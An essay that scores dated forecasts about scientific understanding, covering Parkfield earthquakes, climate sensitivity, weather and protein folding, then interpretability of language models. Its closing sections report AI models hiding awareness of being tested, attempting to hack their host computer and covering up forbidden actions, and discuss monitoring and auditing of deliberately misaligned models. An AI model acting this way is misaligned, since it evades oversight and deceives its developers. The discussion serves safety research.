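| Crick, 1967 | Proposed a complete explanation of *E. coli* | None | Not stated | Still open | None, since he named no date |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 | The human genome sequence | 2005 | Not stated | Achieved in 2003; last gaps closed in 2022 | 0.9, or 2.1 with no gaps |
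| Collins, 2000 | Genetic diagnosis of diseases | 2010 | Not stated | Failed for common diseases; still open | At least 2.6 |
| Collins, 2000 | Treatments based on the genome will start to appear | About 2015 | "Perhaps" | Correct on a generous reading | 1 |
| Collins, 2000 | A complete transformation of therapeutic medicine | 2015–2020, or the 2030s | "Perhaps" | Failed on the earlier reading; not yet due on the later one | At least 1.3 on the earlier reading |
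| Collins and McKusick, 2001 | Predictive tests for as many as a dozen common conditions | 2010 | Not stated | Correct, but the tests predicted little | 0.7 |
| International E. coli Alliance, 2002 | A computer model of the whole bacterium | None | Not stated | Still open; the 2020 model covers about a quarter of the genes | None, since Mori's account gives no date |
| Wanner and colleagues, 2005 | An *E. coli* with around 1,000 genes | 2007 | A hope | Failed; still open in 2019 | At least 7 |
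| Ellison, 2005 | Computers able to simulate every molecule in that cell | 2010–2015 | A "gamble" | Untested, since the cell didn't exist | None |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2016 | Scientists will be able to cure, prevent or manage all diseases | 2100 | Not stated | Not yet due | None yet |

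## When prediction and explanation come apart: earthquakes, climate, weather and proteins

The simulated minimal cell divides on time even though nobody knows what dozens of its genes do. In fields with much longer records, scientists have also predicted well without a full explanation, or explained what they failed to predict. Seismologists failed to predict a California earthquake that they could largely explain afterwards. Climate scientists projected global warming well while one of the main numbers in their theory stayed uncertain for forty years. In weather forecasting and protein science, neural networks now often predict better than the physical models that scientists spent decades building.

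### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in central California, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them are roughly 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, an average of 21.9. Adding that average to the date of the last earthquake, June 1966, puts the next one in mid-1988.

Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, reached nearly the same date with a physical model. They assumed that the movement of the Earth's plates loads the fault by 2.8 cm a year and that each earthquake releases 60 cm of slip, which takes about 21 years to build up again. In their model, the fault has to break once the stress reaches the fault's strength, so "there can be no late characteristic Parkfield earthquakes". Another shock could trigger a break early, and they thought this had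 happened in 1934.

They therefore left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates, numbering the 1857 earthquake 1 and the 1966 earthquake 6. For earthquake number *n*, the line gives a date of about

1836.2 + 21.7*n*

which for the seventh is the beginning of 1988. The 95% confidence interval was 5.2 years either way, so they expected the earthquake before 1993. According to USGS's *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council had ever approved. Scientists covered the area with instruments. After a magnitude 4.7 earthquake in 1992 they issued an alert for a big one within 72 hours, the Missoula Current reports, and journalists came from around the country.

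The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. Counting whole years, the delay ratio is 6.3 for the central date and 2.4 for the end of the interval. The failed 95% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. In an endnote, though, Bakun and Lindh had warned that the 95% meant very little with so few earthquakes, and gave another estimate of 67%, which scores 0.45. They also calculated a 31% probability by assuming that earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate. That estimate scores 0.10, the best of the three, even though it assumed no knowledge of the fault's timing. This comparison rests on only one earthquake, but the model was expected to predict that earthquake well.

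Much of the forecast's error came from leaving out the 1934 earthquake. If we keep all five gaps between earthquakes and treat them as independent draws from a bell curve, the 95% interval for the next one runs to about 2010, which includes the actual date. Bakun and Lindh's reason for dropping the earthquake that didn't fit came from the same model they were using to make the forecast.

The 2004 earthquake was about the expected size and broke the expected stretch of fault. But CISN, California's seismic network, notes that it started at the southeast end and ran northwest, the opposite of the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and that it had no foreshocks. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it did not fulfil the prediction, even late, because a similar earthquake was reasonably likely to happen by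 chance. They also complain that later versions of the model are harder to prove wrong because they have more adjustable parameters.

Two simpler ideas failed as well. The first was that the time to the next earthquake depends on how much the fault slipped in the last one. Jessica Murray and Paul Segall of Stanford University had cast doubt on this before 2004, as Scientific American reported. By 2004, the fault had long since built up enough strain to repeat the slip of 1966. The second was that a longer wait produces a bigger earthquake, but after 38 years the fault produced another magnitude 6. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, mention that a nearby earthquake in 1983 may have relieved some of the stress, but this would explain a delay of only a few years.

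The instruments also picked up no warning. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) concludes that reliable short-term prediction is still not achievable. The rupture seems to have started in a patch less than 30 metres across, which may be too small to detect in time.

Yet Harris and Arrowsmith also write that scientists now have enough data to understand most of what happened in 2004. A forecaster in 1985 might have given a 90% chance that scientists would understand the next Parkfield earthquake within two years after it happened. That forecast would score 0.01 if understanding only requires a good explanation after the event, and 0.81 if it requires knowing roughly when the fault will break.

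Seismologists have become more careful about predicting dates. The old average interval of 21.9 years would have put the next Parkfield earthquake in August 2026. That month Hearn (2026), in *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake*, described preparations for it but gave only the range of past intervals, 12 to 38 years. Hearn lists what makes a rupture stop among the open questions.

### Climate sensitivity

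Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled (Carbon Brief, *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*). In the late nineteenth century, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated it at 4–6°C. In 1979, a US National Research Council panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney gave a range of 1.5–4.5°C. The panel had only two early climate models and allowed a wide margin for what the models left out.

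In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, returned to the same range after raising the lower end to 2°C in 2007. Knutti and Hegerl (2008) wrote of "disturbingly little progress" in narrowing the range after decades of work, and thought the upper limit would remain harder to settle. Clouds cause most of the difficulty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. A small change in how many low clouds form over warm oceans makes a large difference to total warming.

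The range finally narrowed in 2020, when Steven Sherwood and colleagues put the sensitivity at 2.6–3.9°C with 66% probability. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5–4°C, half as wide as the old one, and a best estimate of 3°C, the same as Charney's.

Sherwood's assessment grew out of a 2015 workshop of the World Climate Research Programme, which had made narrowing the range one of its objectives. The assessment combined three kinds of evidence: studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Combining three independent estimates with equal margins of error shrinks the margin by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Some of the improvement therefore came from combining evidence more carefully, and some from learning more about clouds. The result still depends on subjective choices, such as how independent to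 assume the three kinds of evidence are.

#### What the experts expected from research

Few fields have asked their experts how much they expect to learn. For a study published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 American climate scientists. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, says that such interviews take several hours each, partly because experts are systematically overconfident and interviewers have to counter this. The interviewers asked each scientist how likely it was that their own uncertainty about climate sensitivity would *grow* by 25% or more after a 15-year research programme costing $1 billion a year. Curry (2011), in *Climatic Change special issue on uncertainty guidance for the IPCC*, quotes a later article by Morgan that reports answers from 8% to 30%, with an average of 19%.

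When the fifteen years ended in 2010, the IPCC's range had not widened. If we take that range as a stand-in for the scientists' own uncertainty, their average answer gets a Brier score of 0.04, and the most worried scientist's gets 0.09. These are good scores, but all 16 scientists are scored on the same single outcome, and an individual's uncertainty can grow while the official range stays the same. The more useful finding is that experienced researchers saw a real chance of being more uncertain after spending $15 billion, which Morgan says surprised some analysts and decision makers.

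In *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues asked 14 experts a similar question. Most expected research over the next 20 years to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. That period doesn't end until 2030, but the forecast now looks too pessimistic, because the IPCC's 2021 range was 40% narrower than the one it was using in 2010. Ten of the 14 also gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C, a higher probability than the 2021 assessment would support. Some scientists would still agree with the ten; James Hansen and colleagues, for example, argued in 2023 for a sensitivity of about 4.8°C.

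Robert Watson, a White House science official, made a vaguer forecast that proved accurate for climate sensitivity. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he told Congress in 1994 that a substantial reduction of the key uncertainties "needs decades or more". The reduction for climate sensitivity took 26 years.

Gunnar Myhre and colleagues were more optimistic, forecasting in 2015 that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide could halve by 2030, according to Carbon Brief. They argued that as carbon dioxide builds up, its effect increasingly outweighs the uncertain cooling from air pollution, which makes the temperature record easier to interpret even without a breakthrough in understanding clouds. *Predicting future uncertainty constraints on global warming projections* (2016) notes that some studies of climate policy had gone much further and assumed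 perfect knowledge of climate sensitivity in the 2030s.

#### Good projections from uncertain models

Early climate models still projected the warming well. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with them, and 14 were after the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about emissions and other influences on the climate, which depend mostly on what people do rather than on physics.

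Errors in estimates of climate sensitivity matter less over a few decades than over centuries, because the oceans warm slowly. Models that projected different final temperatures could therefore give fairly similar forecasts for the next thirty years. The models also had the main mechanism right. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and by the 1960s Syukuro Manabe could calculate roughly how much this would warm the surface.

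A scientist who promised in 1979 that we would "understand" climate sensitivity by 2013 was right about why the planet warms but wrong about how much. The width of the estimated range is a poor basis for choosing between these verdicts. The US National Academies criticize treating uncertainty as a simple measure of progress, since researchers who discover an overlooked process may have to widen their range even though they know more. The 1979 and 2013 ranges are also not quite equivalent, because Charney's panel gave its range no definite probability, while the IPCC's "likely" meant at least 66%.

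### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists had most of the explanation long before they could use it to forecast the weather. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes argued that one could calculate the future state of the atmosphere from its present state and the laws of motion and heat. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand, using the weather of a single day in 1910, and published the result in 1922. He calculated that the air pressure over part of Germany would change by 145 hectopascals in six hours, more than the difference between a fine day and the centre of a hurricane. The actual pressure hardly changed. His equations were sound, but small errors in the wind measurements had produced a very large error in the result.

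Charney and his colleagues made the first successful computer forecasts in 1950, using simplified equations that avoided this problem. Modern physical models divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Every few hours, forecasters correct the model's estimate of current conditions with new observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations. In a 2015 review, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet found that forecasts had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. They credited better physics, better use of observations and faster computers. This progress didn't depend on first making a single breakthrough, and forecasters could measure their errors every day.

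Neural networks caught up within a few years. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. It feeds each prediction back in as input until it reaches ten days. Its developers gave it no equations of motion and trained it on 39 years of past weather. It was more accurate than the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. In February 2025, the European Centre began running its own learned model alongside the physical one.

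The learned models still depend on physical models. They are trained on reconstructions of past weather, in which a physical model filled the gaps between observations, and their forecasts usually start from an estimate of the atmosphere's state made in the same way.

Tests of whether AI weather models have learned the mechanism give mixed results. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added patches of heat and other disturbances to Pangu-Weather, and it responded much as the real atmosphere should. But in 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the same model doesn't reproduce the "butterfly effect". Very small errors in its starting point grow much more slowly than in physical models or, as far as anyone can tell, in the atmosphere. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data. The model then underestimated the strongest storms,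 although it could forecast strong storms in one ocean if its training data included them in another.

In 1900, the forecast "We will understand the weather by 1910" would have been defensible if it meant understanding the governing laws, though nobody could have used that understanding to plan around the weather. If it meant understanding clouds and thunderstorms in detail, it still has not come true, and its delay ratio is at least 12.6. Public weather forecasts became useful sometime between 1910 and today.

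### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually within a second. In the 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that some proteins refold by themselves after a chemist unravels them, so the sequence of amino acids must determine the shape. Ken Dill and colleagues divide the protein-folding problem into three parts: which forces hold the final shape together, how a chain finds that shape so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence, which is the only part purely about prediction.

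#### IBM's plan

In December 1999 IBM announced that it would spend $100 million on a computer called Blue Gene, to be ready in about five years, and use it to study folding. It would perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second. The company's researchers wanted to simulate the movements of every atom and so learn the mechanism. In 2001 they published an estimate of the work involved:

1. A fairly fast protein folds in about 100 microseconds, and the simulation has to advance in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. That is 10¹¹ steps.
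2. Each step requires about 10⁹ calculations of the force between two atoms, at about 1,000 instructions each.
3. The total is 10²³ instructions, which would take the planned machine 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, for one protein folding once.

IBM reached a quadrillion operations a second in 2008, with a different computer, which gives a delay ratio of 1.8. Blue Gene machines became some of the fastest in the world and were used for a lot of useful science, but that work did not settle how proteins fold. The best simulations came from a rival, D. E. Shaw Research in New York. In 2011 it used a computer built only for this purpose to simulate 12 small proteins, which repeatedly unfolded and folded back into the shapes known from experiments. The largest had 80 amino acids, while a typical human protein has several hundred.

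#### The CASP contests and AlphaFold

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out but not yet published, and give contestants only the amino acid sequences. Assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction. The main score is the percentage of amino acids placed close to the right position, averaged over four definitions of "close" from 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). The organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

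In 2016 the best scores for the hardest proteins were about 40. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved median scores of 87 for the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that "in some sense the problem is solved". Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably in contact in the folded protein. The network predicts the protein's shape from such clues without simulating how the chain folds. It learned to do this by training on many thousands of structures that experimenters had already determined.

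In 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether structure predictors capture how proteins fold. Many predictors build up a shape in stages, and the researchers compared these stages with experimental data on real folding. The stages contained some information about the real pathway, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. However, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found the same year that AlphaFold can distinguish good candidate shapes from bad ones even when given no related sequences. They argue that it has learned something like the energy of a folded protein, which would be part of the physics.

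Predicting the effect of changing a part is a harder test. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold the sequences of proteins with single mutations known to stop them folding properly, and it predicted nearly the normal shape. A simulated cell that keeps dividing after an essential gene is deleted shows the same kind of failure. Newer networks are better at predicting how stable a protein is. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, also generates the range of shapes a protein takes, but not the order in which it passes through them.

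Someone who predicted in 1999 that biologists would "understand protein folding" by 2020 could therefore have claimed success in November 2020 and cited the co-founder of CASP in support. Deane's group would have had good grounds to disagree. A forecast of a score of 90 at CASP could have been checked without dispute, but it would not have addressed the question that IBM set out to answer.

### Score sheet

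The delay ratios count whole years.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Date named | Confidence | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, 1985 | A magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield | 1988, or before 1993 at the latest | 95%, or 67% in an endnote | Failed; an earthquake came in 2004; Brier score 0.90 or 0.45 | 6.3 from the central date, 2.4 from the latest |
| Watson, 1994 | Reducing the key climate uncertainties will take decades | 2014 or later | Not stated | Correct for climate sensitivity | None, since the forecast set only a minimum |
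| Morgan and Keith's experts, 1995 | Their uncertainty about climate sensitivity will grow by 25% or more | 2010 | 19% on average | The published range did not grow; Brier score about 0.04 | None, since they thought it unlikely |
| IBM, 1999 | A computer able to perform a quadrillion operations a second, for studying protein folding | About 2004 | Not stated | IBM reached the speed in 2008; folding still only partly explained | 1.8 for the speed |
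| Zickfeld's experts, 2010 | Research will reduce their uncertainty only modestly | 2030 | Not stated | Not yet due; looks too pessimistic | None yet |
| Myhre and colleagues, 2015 | Uncertainty about the climate's response could halve | 2030 | "Could" | Not yet due | None yet |

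## Forecasts about understanding neural networks

Nobody can fully explain how neural networks forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins, and researchers have made only a few forecasts with dates for when they will be able to. Nearly all of these were made in 2023 or later and concern language models. The forecasts that have come due did well, but they predicted small steps, at most a year ahead. The ambitious ones are for 2027 or later.

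### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about the next interpretability paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He expected the paper to be about sparse autoencoders, which many researchers then thought would make language models understandable.

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons. As the model processes a word, each neuron takes a numerical value, called its activation. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing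 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread".

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing:

1. It takes the list of activations at one point in the model, *x*, and converts it into a much longer list, *f*. Researchers call the entries of *f* features.
2. It tries to rebuild the original activations from the features alone. Call the result *x̂*.
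3. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ*fᵢ* as small as possible. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, which never fall below zero, so nearly all of them stay at zero for any given word. The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty.
4. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. They can then turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's output changes as they expect.

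Anthropic's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May, described features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Casper (2024) scored the predictions the same day in *EIS XIII*. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists all ten with their probabilities.

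| What the paper would include | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates the features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down to test their meaning | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Adjusting a model through its features works better than standard ways of retraining it | 20% | No |
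| Running a model through the autoencoder removes harmful abilities that were absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was present in that data | 25% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault that was absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Large rebuilding errors reveal abnormal behaviour | 15% | No |
| Researchers train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
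| Researchers make arbitrary edits to a model, without choosing ones that suit the method | 5% | No |

The events Casper thought likely were exactly the ones that happened. The average Brier score is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. If Casper's probabilities had been exactly right, the expected average on these ten questions would have been about 0.10, so Casper was either lucky or slightly too cautious. However, Casper was forecasting only 16 days ahead and also judged the outcomes.

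Casper also graded the paper, giving it 1 − *p* points for each thing it included and subtracting *p* points for each thing it did not, where *p* is the stated probability. The net score was −0.74, which is the number of successes, 3, minus the sum of the probabilities, 3.74. The paper therefore did a little worse than Casper expected, even though the forecasts were good.

The three successes repeated what researchers had already done with other models. Most of the other seven would have shown that autoencoders could do a practical task, in several cases better than existing methods. One reader replied that it was valuable just to learn whether the technique worked on a large model.

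A Manifold user allowed researchers another year and asked whether they would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. At one point traders put the chance at 16%. The market resolved to no, which gives that estimate a Brier score of 0.03. The market was small, and the person who ran it presumed the answer was no and invited objections, but did not report searching the literature.

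Other evidence from that period supports the same conclusion. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method that checks the activations for one pattern associated with a concept. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no visible connection to the label. Autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

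Much earlier, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed in a policy paper, quoted in one of the replies to Casper, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Chris Olah, who helped found both Anthropic and this field of research, made a much weaker claim, telling The New York Times that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Two months later, he set out "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

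### Two forecasts from 2023

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 20% of respondents gave this better than even odds. Because the 20% is a share of respondents rather than a probability, it can't itself be given a Brier score.

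The sceptics look right so far. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users who want to know the reasons for an answer would naturally look there. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Researchers now have tools that translate activations into plain English, which could eventually change this assessment, but the people who use them are mostly developers.

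The other forecast came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then check that the system was safe. As part of that check, automated interpretability tools would search the system's internals for signs of problems, while other tests looked for bad behaviour. OpenAI had just published an early attempt at such a tool, which used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

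Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four-year period, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The forecast's deadline is July 2027, and with seven months left, nobody has solved the problem.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

The best-known dated forecast about interpretability comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the company's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for a model.

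The two targets sound similar, but their dates are three to eight years apart. Companies often set goals they know they may miss, so the bet is probably the better guide to what Amodei expected.

Amodei had two main reasons for optimism. The first was that researchers had begun to trace circuits, the steps by which some features activate others. For example, when someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The second was an exercise in which one group at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other groups found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

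Both results were at an early stage. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. That summer, the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reported that other groups could reproduce the circuit-tracing method on several models, but that it explained only a minority of prompts.

Nobody has said exactly how to judge the 2027 goal, and its terms leave a lot of room:

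| Term | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Detect" | Help to confirm or explain a problem that people already suspect | Find a problem before it shows in the model's behaviour |
| "Most model problems" | Over half of the flaws that researchers plant in test models | Over half of the serious problems that later come to light in real use |
| "Reliably" | Works for experts on some models | Works on every new model, with few false alarms |
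| "By 2027" | By the end of 2027 | By the start of 2027 |

"Most" is the hardest term to check, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Researchers can count the flaws they plant themselves, but these may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. In a reasonable test, one team would use interpretability tools, another would see only the model's behaviour, and researchers would compare how many planted flaws each team found. They could then check the result against problems that emerge after release.

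### What the tools can do in 2026

The most relevant new tool is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes building one from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on.

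Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the tool helped researchers trace this to malformed training data. The newsletter also reports that Claude sometimes detected that it was in a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool picked up signs of this detection more than 5% of the time, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test. The tool picked up the same signs 4% of the time in ordinary use, so a reading just over 5% means little by itself. The readings also changed as predicted when researchers made the tests more realistic, which is better evidence.

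Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent and asked it to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agent was better at finding the root cause than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem. The 2027 goal requires this kind of result, but this one comes from a single misaligned model. MATS, a research training programme, lists a different auditing method among its projects for May 2026. That method found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted, with no prior information about what to look for, which is impressive but still short of the "most" that the goal requires.

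These tools can detect a problem without explaining it. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the network that writes the descriptions is itself a black box, and it tends to produce guesses when it lacks the relevant information. A developer could use such a network to learn that a model is cheating and still not know how the model works.

Knowing what a feature stands for may also not be enough to predict the effect of changing it. Anthropic studied why an earlier Mythos model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found active features for security risks and unsafe code. According to Astral Codex Ten, blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to identify actions that were too risky. A person who knew only the features' labels might have expected blocking them to improve the model's behaviour.

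Another new method, the Jacobian lens, has passed a test of this kind. It estimates which words a model's intermediate activations make it more likely to say. When Claude is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, it answers "the euro", and the lens detects "France" in the intermediate activations, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, the answer changed to match. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably. These explanations hold up under intervention, but they are partial and cover short chains of reasoning.

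#### A smaller goal that came due

Anthropic also set itself a more modest target. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal, dated 19 February and due on 1 October 2026, to use interpretability in safety assessments so that it "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts and high confidence in the rest, noting that its current practices were already fairly similar.

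On 19 October Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, included interpretability evidence. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. Anthropic then retired the goal and has not yet chosen a new one for alignment, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026).

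The interpretability part appears to have succeeded, since the tools revealed signs of test awareness that Claude never mentioned. But Anthropic was judging its own work, and it did not directly address in its update whether the signal went beyond what behavioural methods could show. Another goal on the same list was much easier to grade. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it paid to do so, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

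Anthropic could probably claim success on its larger goal by the end of 2027 under the lenient readings, but it seems unable to meet the strict ones by then. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that interpretability is increasingly needed to investigate such incidents. A tool that met the strict standard would have found most of the tendencies behind these incidents before release.

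### Two teams change their aim

As these dates approached, two leading teams stopped treating a complete explanation as their main aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a "strategic pivot" away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would now start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and that it was well placed to solve, and would measure progress on practical tasks.

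Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were one reason for the team's pivot. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave another in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had been impressed by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was in a safety test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse, which did not require a full account of the model. Nanda had already argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. His view was close to the opposite of Amodei's forecast a few weeks earlier.

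Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says the team had aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

The reasons for the switch are mostly about urgency. As models do more reasoning that doesn't appear in their output, developers need ways to monitor the activations directly. They also need to find out why a model misbehaved and to predict how training will shape its behaviour in new situations. A team that expected to achieve full understanding soon would have had less reason to switch, though the switch doesn't imply that Anthropic thinks full understanding is impossible.

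### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Google DeepMind's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao thinks that full understanding is still worth pursuing and that the field has made steady progress towards simple circuits that faithfully account for what a network does. Weeks earlier, Gao and colleagues had trained small language models in which most weights were zero. The circuits that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models. The researchers had trouble making such models much larger while keeping them interpretable.

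Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, thinks ordinary networks may already be readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including some he had helped produce. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

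The last layer of that network looked hopeless because almost none of its neurons were interpretable. But engineers have since changed how they design networks, for unrelated reasons, and when Cammarata made these changes to the network but kept its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Many neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions turn out to have started with one and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

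In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The two projects studied different models with different tools, so comparing the figures is a poor way to measure the field's progress. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single job.

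If he is right, researchers were largely mistaken about one of the main obstacles of the past few years, and they can study networks without first building a second network to untangle them. That would make full understanding more likely, but even after learning what every neuron responds to, researchers would still have to explain how millions of them work together.

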